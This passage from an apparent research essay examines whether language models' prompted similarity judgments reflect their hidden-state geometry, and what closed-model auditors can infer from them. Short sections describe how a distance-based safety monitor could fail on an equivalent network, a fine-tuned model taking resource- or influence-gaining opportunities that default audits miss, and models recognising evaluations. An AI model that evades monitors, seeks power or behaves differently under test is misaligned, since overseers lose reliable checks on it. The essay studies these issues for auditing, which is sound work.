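The freedom varies across the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use the example of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on. The model compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token by taking inner products. Multiplying all the queries by one invertible matrix and all the keys by a compensating one leaves the inner products unchanged, so distances between keys are as arbitrary as distances between final hidden states. The same change does not affect the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so it gives no reason to doubt distances there.

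Yao and colleagues conclude that if changing a model's weights alters some quantity but not the model's function, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the function. An auditor who cares only about behaviour, such as which applicants a model rejects, can therefore reasonably ignore distances between hidden states. But a safety monitor that flags hidden states close to known bad examples depends on those distances, so it could work on one version of a network and fail on another that computes the same function.

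With access to the hidden states, an analyst can choose a measure that the transformation does not affect. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitened versions of the two networks differ by at most a rotation, so they give the same triplets. However, whitening makes directions in which the hidden states barely vary count as much as the main ones. Another choice is the distance between logits, which is the length of U(x − y), where U is the output weights. This is the W(x − y) rule with W = U, and it ignores anything in the hidden state that does not affect the next token. Either choice makes the triplets well defined, but a model might use neither measure when it answers similarity questions.

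### What the outputs do determine

For a large family of models, equal outputs still determine the final layer's representation up to a linear transformation, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state the result for models that calculate logits as inner products, which include most language models. If two such models have hidden states of the same size and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible matrix converts one model's final hidden states into the other's.

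The theorem requires diversity, meaning that neither the hidden states nor the output weights are confined to fewer dimensions than the layer has. The model must have more possible outputs than dimensions, as language models usually do. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

If an invertible matrix maps one model's hidden states to another's, the two models share some geometry. A hidden state that lies halfway between two others in one model also does so in the other. If a property such as grammatical number can be computed from one model's hidden states with a linear formula, it can be computed from the other's with a different linear formula. But distances, angles and nearest neighbours can differ between the models, and these are the properties that triplets describe.

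Real models rarely have identical outputs, so Nielsen and colleagues study models whose outputs are only close. A standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities two models assign, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the outputs are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear transformation comes close to matching their hidden states.

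The reason is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two models see a picture of a cat:

| Label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| dog | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| truck | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The KL divergence is about 0.002, but the gap between the logits for dog and truck is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, so the picture lies on the dog side in one space and on the truck side in the other. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models this way, with the groups of hidden states in a different order. As they lengthened the output vectors, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear transformation matches the two sets of hidden states perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

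They also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity is at most about 1 anyway, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for 4,096 dimensions. Their trained image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to apply. Even a dissimilarity of zero would not recover the original distances, because the measure is designed to ignore certain linear transformations.

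A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small difference between two networks' logits also limits how far their representations can differ. It tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher's hidden states encoded both the class of a bird and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of its crest. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a linear formula could recover the attribute from their hidden states only slightly more often than chance. Students trained to match the logits kept much more of the attribute information.

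Triplet answers are even less informative than the probabilities these students imitated. Two models that choose the same option in every triplet can still differ in the probabilities they give to other tokens and in how they respond to prompts unrelated to similarity.

### Whether training settles the matter

One objection is that nobody stretches a trained network's hidden states by a factor of four. Training may favour some of the possible solutions so strongly that the rest hardly matter.

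Suppose one weight leads into the first hidden coordinate and one leads out, both equal to 1, so the sum of their squares is 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 4 and dividing the outgoing one by 4 leaves the output unchanged but raises the sum to about 16.06. Many training methods penalise large squared weights, so they would favour the original weights.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out fully for linear networks with one hidden layer. Without a constraint on the weights, networks that compute the same function can have almost any similarities between their hidden states. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still correct. But if the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, the inner products and distances between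 hidden states are unique.

However, the answer depends on what the network minimises. If it instead minimises the size of its hidden states together with its output weights, the similarities are again unique but generally differ from those given by the smallest weights. In the hierarchy task, they reflected only the hierarchy, whereas the smallest weights gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. Anyone who relies on this argument has to know what training pushed the network to minimise.

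Braun and colleagues show that resistance to noise in the weights forces a network's internal similarities to reflect the task, but neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs does. They found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks, though these were much smaller than a language model.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations across random starts, which suggests that large models may vary less. The vision models' shared dimensions also suggest some convergence. But when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with only two dimensions in its last hidden layer, trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs had almost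 the same test loss, although their probabilities differed considerably.

The claim that training favours particular hidden distances is therefore empirical and may hold for some architectures and layers but not others. Inferring hidden distances from prompted triplets also requires assuming that the model's answers follow those distances, without ignoring or reweighting any important direction. Researchers can test both assumptions only in open-weight models.

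## What happens when language models are asked

Two networks can have identical outputs but different hidden distances, so a model's answers need not agree with its hidden states. In trained models, the answers and hidden states might still agree closely. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this most directly.

### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

The eight instruction-tuned models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns as cues, and together they completed more than 17.5 million trials. In the forced-choice task, the model picked two words related to the cue from 16 candidates. In the free-association task, it received only the cue and wrote five associated words, repeating this 126 times per cue. The tasks produced almost the same number of responses per cue, 626 for forced choice and 630 for free association.

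The models did not always follow the instructions. On the first attempt, 85% of forced-choice answers were valid, ranging from 62% for the worst model to 97% for the best. After the researchers repeated the request, 96% were valid.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared words by their response profiles. A word's profile records which words the model chose for it. Suppose the model chose "cat", "fur", "leash" and "bark" for "dog", and "cat", "fur", "forest" and "pack" for "wolf". The profiles share two of their four words, so their cosine similarity is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5. Each model's forced choices also imply about 44 million triplets, but the researchers did not fit an ordinal embedding to them, and they name three-item comparisons as a topic for future work.

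Before comparing the profiles, the researchers gave more weight to words that a model seldom chose. In the forced-choice task, a word the model chose for c of the 5,000 cues has a weight of about ln(5,000/c). A word chosen for 625 cues, which is about average, has a weight of 2.1, and a word chosen for 50 has a weight of 4.6.

A profile discards some of the information in the answers. The model has to choose two words from every group of 16, even if none is closely related to the cue. If one group for "dog" contains "wolf", "cat" and "puppy", the model must reject at least one of them. In another group, it may have to choose "ceiling" and "tango". The profile for "dog" could then include "ceiling" and leave out "wolf". An ordinal embedding would handle this better, because it would treat the rejection of "wolf" only as evidence that the two chosen words in that group are closer to "dog" than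 "wolf" is.

### How well the answers match the hidden states

For each model, Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 pairs of nouns and correlated the similarity of their profiles with the cosine similarity of their mean-centred hidden states. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were the same by both measures.

They then repeated both comparisons with three other sources of similarity. The first is FastText, an older set of word vectors trained on web text, and the second is BERT, an early language model. The third is the average similarity of the same two nouns in the hidden states of the other seven models. The correlations in the table are averages over all eight models, all layers and the four ways of extracting a hidden state.

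| Source of similarity | Correlation with the target's hidden states | Shared among the 5 nearest neighbours | Shared among the 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Target's forced choices | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| Target's free associations | 0.18 | 18% | under 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |
| Chance | 0 | 0.1% | 4% |

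The forced choices clearly contain information about the hidden states. On average, one of a word's five nearest neighbours by hidden state is also among its five nearest by forced choice, which is about 200 times the rate expected by chance.

But the forced choices match the hidden similarities only loosely. A correlation of 0.43 means that a straight-line prediction from the forced choices accounts for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in hidden similarities. On average, four of a word's five nearest neighbours differ between the two measures.

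Other models' hidden states predict a target model's hidden states much better than the target's own answers do. Schiekiera and colleagues note that the correlation for forced choices is 58% of the correlation for other models' hidden states (0.43/0.74). Forced choices explain only 34% as much variation (0.43²/0.74²).

This comparison puts the forced-choice answers at some disadvantage. The average over seven models combines precise numbers from more than 200 layers, whereas the forced choices provide less than one bit of information for each of the 12.5 million pairs of nouns. A low correlation could therefore arise because the answers are too coarse, because the profiles discard too much information, or because the model's answers follow something other than these hidden distances.

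A simulation could help separate these causes. The analyst would use the hidden states to compute which two of the 16 candidates are closest to each cue, build profiles from these choices, and correlate the profiles with the hidden states. If the correlation were about 0.43, the coarse answers and the profiles would be enough to explain the loose match. If it were 0.9, most of the mismatch would come from the model's answers.

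### Why free association does worse

Free association gives a much lower correlation than forced choice, though the number of responses is almost the same. The reason seems to be that free association covers far fewer words. A model tends to repeat itself when it associates freely, so its 630 responses to a cue contain only about 22 different words on average and give no information about the thousands of nouns it never produces. The forced-choice task covers all 4,999 other nouns, because the model accepts or rejects each one.

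Each profile contains so few words that two related cues may share none, which gives them a cosine similarity of zero, the same as two unrelated cues. Compressing the free-association profiles into a few hundred dimensions raised their correlation with the hidden states, which supports this explanation. The same compression made little difference to the forced-choice results.

Forced choice did better than free association in 20 of 21 noun categories and tied with it in the other, words about quantity. Its advantage was largest for abstract nouns, such as words for thoughts and feelings. The match was closer for common words than for rarer ones, with correlations of 0.47 for the most frequent third of the vocabulary and 0.37 for the least frequent third.

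### The effect of layer and context

The correlation depends on the layer and on the text around the word. Hidden states from a prompt about a single word matched the forced choices best about 30% of the way through the network, while hidden states averaged over 50 ordinary sentences matched best at about 72%.

| Source of the hidden state | Correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|
| Average over 50 sentences | 0.35 |
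| Question about the word's meaning | 0.43 |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 |

The free-association instructions gave as good a match as the forced-choice instructions, even though the forced-choice instructions put the network in the same situation as the task. The match seems to depend on the prompt directing attention to the word itself. Ordinary sentences mix different senses and topics. They also weaken the agreement between models, with a correlation with the other models' hidden states of 0.57 for the averages over sentences and about 0.8 for the other three sources.

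Results for individual models vary more widely. Averaged over layers, the correlation was 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions and 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences. Without access to a closed model's hidden states, an analyst can't tell where in this range the model would fall.

### What the answers add to the other predictors

Any competent language model will treat "dog" and "wolf" as similar, so we can predict part of what a new model's answers will reveal without asking it anything. Schiekiera and colleagues used a regression to test whether the answers reveal anything more.

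For each pair of words, the regression combined five similarities, which came from FastText, BERT, the other models' hidden states, the target model's forced choices and its free associations. The researchers fitted the weights using 4,000 of the nouns and then predicted the hidden-state similarity of every pair among the remaining 1,000. The fitting had not used the hidden states of those 1,000 nouns, but the target model had already answered questions about them.

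Without the target's answers, the regression accounted for 0.569 of the variation in the new words' hidden similarities. Adding both kinds of answers raised this to 0.587, a gain of 0.018. The paper also reports that free associations alone added 0.002 and forced choices alone added 0.022, which is more than both together. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. An uninformative predictor can make predictions for new words slightly worse, so adding the free associations to the forced choices may have lowered the result by 0.004. The figures could also be averages over different sets of results.

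In either case, the gain is about 0.02, or 4% to 5% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained. If the forced choices had contained only new information, they would have added about 0.18, the square of their own correlation. So, as a rough estimate, nine-tenths of what the forced choices reveal about a model's hidden similarities was already available from FastText, BERT and the other models.

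The gain also depends on how the analyst prepares the hidden states. Without mean-centring, forced choices added only 0.004 on average, although this again does not match the totals, which rise by 0.010, from 0.493 to 0.503. Some individual gains were much larger, such as 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over sentences.

An analyst could not fit the regression in the same way for a closed model, because the fit uses the model's hidden states. Regression weights fitted to open models might work for a closed one, but this experiment did not test that.

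Schiekiera and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a given word's profile of similarities. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choices and 58.7% with free associations, when guessing would give 12.5%. The forced choices are therefore highly distinctive, but the distinctive part may not reflect the hidden distances, because a model that tends to pick certain words or certain places in the list would also be easy to recognise.

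### Similar hidden states, different answers

The correlation of 0.74 between models suggests that models trained on similar text arrive at similar arrangements of words, but some of the similarity may not come from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They used centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same arrangement up to a rotation and a change of scale. Trained models scored 0.61 on average with one another, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.86.

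Usama and Chang also found that models' hidden states were more alike when the models gave different answers (0.95) than when they gave the same answer (0.91), so similar hidden states do not guarantee similar behaviour.

These experiments used whole problems rather than single nouns, and a different measure of similarity, so their figures do not carry over directly. They do suggest repeating the noun comparison on untrained networks, which would show how much of the 0.74 comes from training and how much from shared features of the input, such as overlapping spelling.

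### Maps from 77 models

Other researchers have asked models for triplet judgments and fitted maps to the answers. In the study of 77 models, Studdiford and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's 35,000 answers about 128 objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to match one based on human judgments as closely as possible, and measured the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map explained.

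Even unrelated maps get a score above zero, because a rotation in 30 dimensions can always bring some of the points closer together. For two random clouds of 128 points spread evenly over 30 dimensions, the expected score is roughly 0.16. The differences between models' scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. It added 0.13 to the score on average, after allowing for the model's size, architecture and other properties. Models with wider layers also scored higher. The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 words for emotions, and instruction tuning again had a clear positive effect.

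Studdiford and colleagues conclude that this training brings a model's representations closer to those of people, but their data also fit a simpler explanation. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may misread the question or give an answer that isn't one of the options. Its answers will then be noisy and its map will lack clear structure, even if its hidden states are just as human-like as those of a tuned model. Researchers would have to compare the hidden states before and after tuning to distinguish between the two explanations.

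The study did not make that comparison. Studdiford and colleagues give two reasons for using answers instead of hidden states: nobody has a general method for finding the parts of different models that hold this kind of knowledge, and giving people and models the same test is fairer. Both are good reasons for a comparison with people, but using answers means that the study's "representations" are maps of answers, and we cannot tell from the study whether those maps match anything inside the models.

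General ability does not guarantee a human-like map. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks, and the old FastText vectors scored notably high.

### Millions of odd-one-out judgments

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected far more answers from fewer models. GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which saw photographs, each made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments. People had answered the same questions about the 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers used SPoSE to fit a map to each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions to match an existing map of human judgments.

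| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy as a share of the ceiling | 87% | 86% | 95% |
| The same share, after subtracting chance from both | 74% | 74% | 91% |

The last row is the fairer comparison because it corrects for guessing, which alone would be right a third of the time. By this measure, a single fixed map misses about a quarter of the predictable variation in the models' choices, but only a tenth of that in people's. This may be because the models' similarity scale shifts more from question to question, or because SPoSE's assumptions, which its designers chose with people in mind, suit the models less well.

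The noise ceilings are also surprisingly low. Du and colleagues estimated them by repeating 1,000 questions at least 14 times each at a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a model should give almost the same answer every time, so something other than ordinary sampling probably made the answers vary.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini are closed, so the researchers used two open models to compare answers with hidden states. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-VL 7B about every possible set of three from 48 objects. The similarity of two objects was the proportion of trials in which the model kept them together. They correlated this with similarities based on the cosine distances between hidden states, and compared both with human judgments:

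| Correlation between | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers and its hidden states | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Model's answers and people's answers | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Model's hidden states and people's answers | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The correlations between answers and hidden states are in the same range as those for forced choice, although the objects, task and layers differ. Squaring them gives 0.30 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. Both correlations are based on 48 objects, so they are less certain than the averages over 5,000 nouns.

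Du and colleagues suggest that maps of answers are a feasible way to probe closed models, partly because the answers matched human judgments better than the hidden states did. That match is a good reason to use answers to study how human-like a model's behaviour is, but no reason to think that the answers reveal its hidden states. Qwen's answers resembled people's answers far more than they resembled its own hidden states.

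The choice of layer may explain some of the gap. For Qwen, the researchers used the last layer of the part that processes images, which comes before the language part. The language part could reorganise the information considerably before the model answers. For Llama, they averaged the last layer over all the words of an object's description, whereas Schiekiera and colleagues found the best match for single-word prompts much earlier in the network.

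Fitting the maps does not seem to cause most of the loss. Du and colleagues also fitted SPoSE maps to triplets computed from the hidden states of open models. These maps predicted new computed triplets with about 90% of the accuracy of the original hidden states, so a map fitted to such triplets preserves most of their order.

A closer test would compare individual triplets. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) does this for people and models by counting how often the choice computed from each layer matches the majority human choice. The human data cover 2,555 triplets with at least 17 judgments each. Replacing the human majority with the model's own prompted answer would show how often the model's answers agree with each of its layers, without using profiles or maps.

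### Is there one similarity scale?

Fitting a map assumes that a model's choices always depend on the same distances. Tversky's experiment with countries showed that this assumption can fail for people, because the other options can affect which one they choose. The forced-choice data cannot show how often it failed for the models, since each cue and candidate appeared together only once.

Wording has a larger effect. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 46 round objects, of which 25 were artefacts such as balls and 21 were fruits and vegetables. The two groups cover similar ranges of size, so an orange is more like a pumpkin in kind but more like a tennis ball in size. A model's answer shows whether it is using kind or size.

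They asked three open models 2,500 triplet questions in each of three wordings. One asked about the kind of thing, one about size, and a neutral one simply asked which item was most similar. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional map to each set of answers and correlated it with maps of people's judgments of kind and size:

| Model | Neutral wording, human kind map | Neutral wording, human size map | Kind wording, human kind map | Size wording, human size map |
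|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

When the question was worded neutrally, the models mostly judged by kind. Prompting for size produced many more correct size judgments than the other methods in the study, so the information must have been available to the models. But an analyst who asked only the neutral question could easily conclude that they hardly represent size.

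In the last column, asking about size made the map more like the human size map in only one of the three models, and it made the match much worse for Qwen. This may be because people's judgments of size still partly reflect kind, so a model that ignored kind completely would give more accurate answers but a less human map. The order of the options may also have affected the results, since the researchers used only one order for each question.

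Small changes to the instructions can alter a model's measured similarity to people without any change to the model. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. They then repeated the task with instructions that insisted on a rating from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence justification. Neither change affects what the questions mean, but the ratings generally agreed better with people's the second time. The experiment used numerical ratings, so triplet judgments may not be equally sensitive to wording.

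### Different tasks, different maps

If a model has one underlying scale, different tasks should produce similar maps. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* by comparing maps of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from three tasks: listing each item's features, answering triplet questions, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

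The human maps agreed well. The feature and triplet maps shared 96% of their variation, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the triplet and rating maps 72%. This agreement is impressive because the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, while the triplet judgments and ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and the triplets were collected about 20 years after the features.

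GPT-3's maps agreed with each other less than the human maps did. Its feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps, but its rating map shared less than half of its variation with either of its other two maps. The triplet map still predicted 78% of GPT-3's new triplet answers, compared with 75% for people, so predicting new answers well did not mean that the map would apply to another task.

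Suresh and colleagues also compared the maps with word vectors from GPT-3's hidden layers. The feature map shared 66% of its variation with these vectors, while the triplet map shared at most about half. For this model, asking thousands of yes-or-no questions such as "Are alligators ectothermic?" recovered more of the internal arrangement than asking for triplet judgments did.

The researchers conclude that language models may lack a stable conceptual core of the kind people seem to have. But GPT-3 may have had a stable arrangement and simply been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human maps also average over many people, which removes individual inconsistencies. The items come from only two groups, tools and reptiles, so most of the variation in a good map is the distance between the groups, and the scores depend little on the arrangement within each one.

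GPT-3 is also long obsolete. Its results are a reason to repeat the test on current models, which are far better at following instructions, but they don't show how those models behave. The experiment with round objects is more recent, but its models are small by current standards. It suggests testing whether a model has a stable scale for each wording, since a capable respondent should answer questions about size differently from questions about kind.

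### Changing the activations

The correlations above don't show whether the hidden distances play any part in how the model arrives at its answers. The distances and answers could agree because both reflect the same facts about the world. Usama and Chang give an example of information that a network holds but seems to hardly use. A simple classifier trained on one model's hidden states predicted whether another model would answer a problem correctly with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for shuffled labels. But removing the directions the classifier used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

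In their study of round objects, Studdiford and colleagues did alter activations and observe the similarity judgments. They used three methods:

- Task vectors. The researchers gave the model a series of solved triplets, all judged by size or all by kind, and copied the hidden state at the final position. They then inserted it into a question that contained no examples.
- Difference in means. They averaged the hidden states for two contrasting sets of examples, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the model's hidden state.
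- Sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to describe a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. The researchers changed the strength of selected features.

If the models' answers depended on these activations in the expected way, the changes should have moved the maps towards human judgments of kind or size. The results were weak, and all three methods produced fewer correct answers than asking about kind or size in words.

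Gemma 2 9B was the only model the researchers tested with all three methods. When they steered it towards kind, its maps correlated with the human kind map at 0.52 to 0.59, whereas the neutral question had given 0.71 without any change to the activations. When they steered it towards size, only the sparse autoencoder produced a significant correlation with the human size map, at 0.56, almost the same as the 0.55 from the neutral question.

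These comparisons are not exact, because the altered runs used a terser format with no instructions, which may have lowered the scores. The number of size questions answered correctly did vary by method, and was highest with the sparse autoencoder, so the choice of alteration affected the answers. But the results don't establish that the researchers had found the activations that set the similarity scale.

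The experiment also did not test the link that matters most for maps, because it did not move the objects relative to one another. It altered the hidden state just before the answer, which may contain the instruction to judge by size or by kind. Schiekiera and colleagues recommend a more specific test, in which researchers alter particular activations and check whether the model's similarity structure shifts as predicted.

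For example, a researcher could choose a layer, move the hidden state for "orange" a short way towards "tennis ball", and use the new distances to predict which triplet answers will change. They would then ask the model those questions, and repeat the test with a movement of the same length in a random direction. If the predicted answers changed after the movement towards "tennis ball" but not after the random one, the distances at that layer would have a role in producing the judgments. Comparing predictions from Euclidean, cosine and whitened distances would show which measure predicts the changes best.

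## Which audit claims the judgments can support

In a judgment-based audit, an outside examiner asks a closed model similarity questions and draws conclusions about its insides from the answers. The auditor of the model that screens job applications could draw conclusions of very different strength from the same answers:

| Claim | What the auditor has to assume | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
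| Two versions answer differently | The settings match, and the versions disagree more than two runs of one version would | Statistics and experiments |
| The model groups certain concepts when asked | Its similarity scale is stable for a given wording, and the order of the options does not drive the answers | Checks on the answers themselves |
| Its hidden states have the same geometry | The answers follow the distances at some layer, without ignoring or reweighting any direction | Theory rules out a proof from answers alone, and experiments show a loose match |
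| It has or lacks a certain feature | To show presence, the answers track the feature and not something correlated with it. To show absence, some tested question would have revealed it | Partial for presence, none for absence |
| It has a hidden aim | The aim affects similarity answers in a way that nothing harmless would | None so far |

### Two versions answer differently

This claim is about the answers alone, so it needs no map, link function or number of dimensions. The auditor asks both versions the same questions and compares their disagreement with the disagreement between two runs of one version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the comparison of two runs a null test. He asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice. The two runs differed significantly for two configurations, the number expected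 by chance at the usual 5% level.

A few answers can be enough to identify a model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Parikh then checked 96 services that sell access to open models through the marketplace OpenRouter. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One service advertised Llama 4 Maverick but was running Gemma 4.

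A difference in answers does not show what caused it. One of the other mismatched services gave answers that fitted the advertised model with its reasoning switched off. Providers can also add a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. In Parikh's tests, a one-line system prompt lowered the identification rate by 6 to 16 percentage points. The auditor can therefore claim that the service has changed, but not that the network's weights have changed.

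Matching answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and then tested whether it would take opportunities to gain resources or influence. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the model declined these opportunities about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. An auditor who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

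### Detecting one change among 300 concepts

Suppose the developer updates the screening model, and the auditor has a list of 300 concepts that includes occupations, groups of people and personal qualities. The list yields about 13.4 million triplets. If the concepts vary in five dimensions, dn ln n is about 8,600. Experiments with error-free answers suggest that a good map takes about twice that many triplets, or 17,000.

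Suppose the update affects only "nurse", and half of the triplets containing "nurse" get a new answer. Each triplet has three concepts, so 3 in 300 triplets, or 1%, contain "nurse", and the update changes 0.5% of all triplets. The chance that none of m random questions has a changed answer is 0.995^m, which falls to 5% when m is about 600. If the auditor puts 600 error-free random questions to both versions, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer will differ.

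Detecting a change takes fewer questions than mapping because a single changed answer is enough. Mapping 300 concepts in five dimensions requires fixing 1,500 coordinates. Detecting a change of this kind takes about 2n questions, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The size of the change matters more:

| What the update changes | Error-free questions for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
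| 5% of all triplets | 59 |
| Half of the triplets containing one concept | about 600 |
| 5% of the triplets containing one concept | about 6,000 |

An auditor who already suspects that "nurse" has changed can limit the questions to triplets that contain it, and five such questions have a 97% chance of revealing the change. If the auditor has no particular concept in mind, a changed answer shows only that at least one of the three concepts in the triplet has moved. A few more questions about each concept, using triplets that exclude the other two, would usually show which.

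Noise greatly increases the number of questions needed. Suppose each version gives its less common answer 10% of the time. The two versions' answers then differ 18% of the time on an unchanged triplet (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 82% of the time on a changed one. The update to "nurse" raises the overall rate of disagreement from 18% to only 18.3%. The auditor would need about 157,000 questions to detect that rise with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. Even if each version gave its less common answer only 1% of the time, the auditor would need about 10,000 questions, compared with 600 without noise.

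The auditor can avoid most of this work by repeating only the questions on which the two versions disagree. The auditor could ask each version 730 questions once, find that they disagree on about 134, and ask those another 15 times each, for a total of about 2,700 answers per version. Comparing the majority answers would again detect the change with 95% probability, with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. But if the developer is about to withdraw the old version, the auditor has to collect the repeats for all 730 questions in advance, which takes about 11,000 answers.

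This plan assumes that every question has the same error rate. When two options are almost equally close, the majority answer may change from one day to the next even if the model does not. The auditor can drop such questions or compare answer frequencies instead of majorities. Paraphrases of a triplet also tend to produce the same answer, so they do not count as separate evidence. Kaplan therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

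### Close calls as detectors

Questions with nearly tied options complicate mapping but can be the best ones for detecting a change. Suppose the logits of two answers are equal, and an update raises one of them by 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, the model's probability of choosing that answer rises from 50% to 88%. If the logits had started 1 apart, the model would have given the same answer every time, before and after the update.

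In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a tied question to almost any small change in the weights grows without limit, while that of an untied question falls to zero. To find ties, they send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later send each prompt three more times and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

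Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models that they had altered by known amounts. With hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of these, the provider's public log showed that it had replaced an older Mistral model with a different one.

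Unannounced changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months. That method needs the probabilities of the model's possible answers, which many services do not provide.

None of these monitoring systems uses similarity questions. The theory of ties applies to any prompt, so nearly tied triplets should work too, but random prompts are easier to produce. Triplets have an advantage only if the auditor wants to know whether the model now treats particular concepts differently.

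### The model groups certain concepts when asked

An auditor can often test a suspected grouping without a map. To find out whether the model associates nursing with women, the auditor can ask it whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" or to "man". Asking this about 40 occupations in three wordings, with the options in both orders, takes 240 questions. A map is more useful for finding groupings that the auditor had not thought of.

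The auditor can check the assumptions behind this claim by swapping the options, repeating questions and varying the wording.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) shows why an audit's conclusion has to include the wording of the prompt. The study had seven models assign positive and negative words to "cisgender" or "transgender", in English and Spanish. Each assignment resembles a triplet with the word as anchor. In most categories, the models tended to pair the negative words with "transgender", although they showed no bias when asked about it explicitly. An auditor who used only the explicit question would have reported that the models were unbiased.

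A grouping also doesn't establish what the model will do with a job application. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, cite evidence that word-association answers predict biased behaviour better than measures based on a model's internal embeddings. If so, the answers may be more useful to this auditor than the hidden states. But the auditor can also test the behaviour directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

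A model may also answer differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 models could tell records of evaluations from records of real use well above chance, correctly ranking a random pair, one of each kind, 76% to 89% of the time.

### The hidden states have the same geometry

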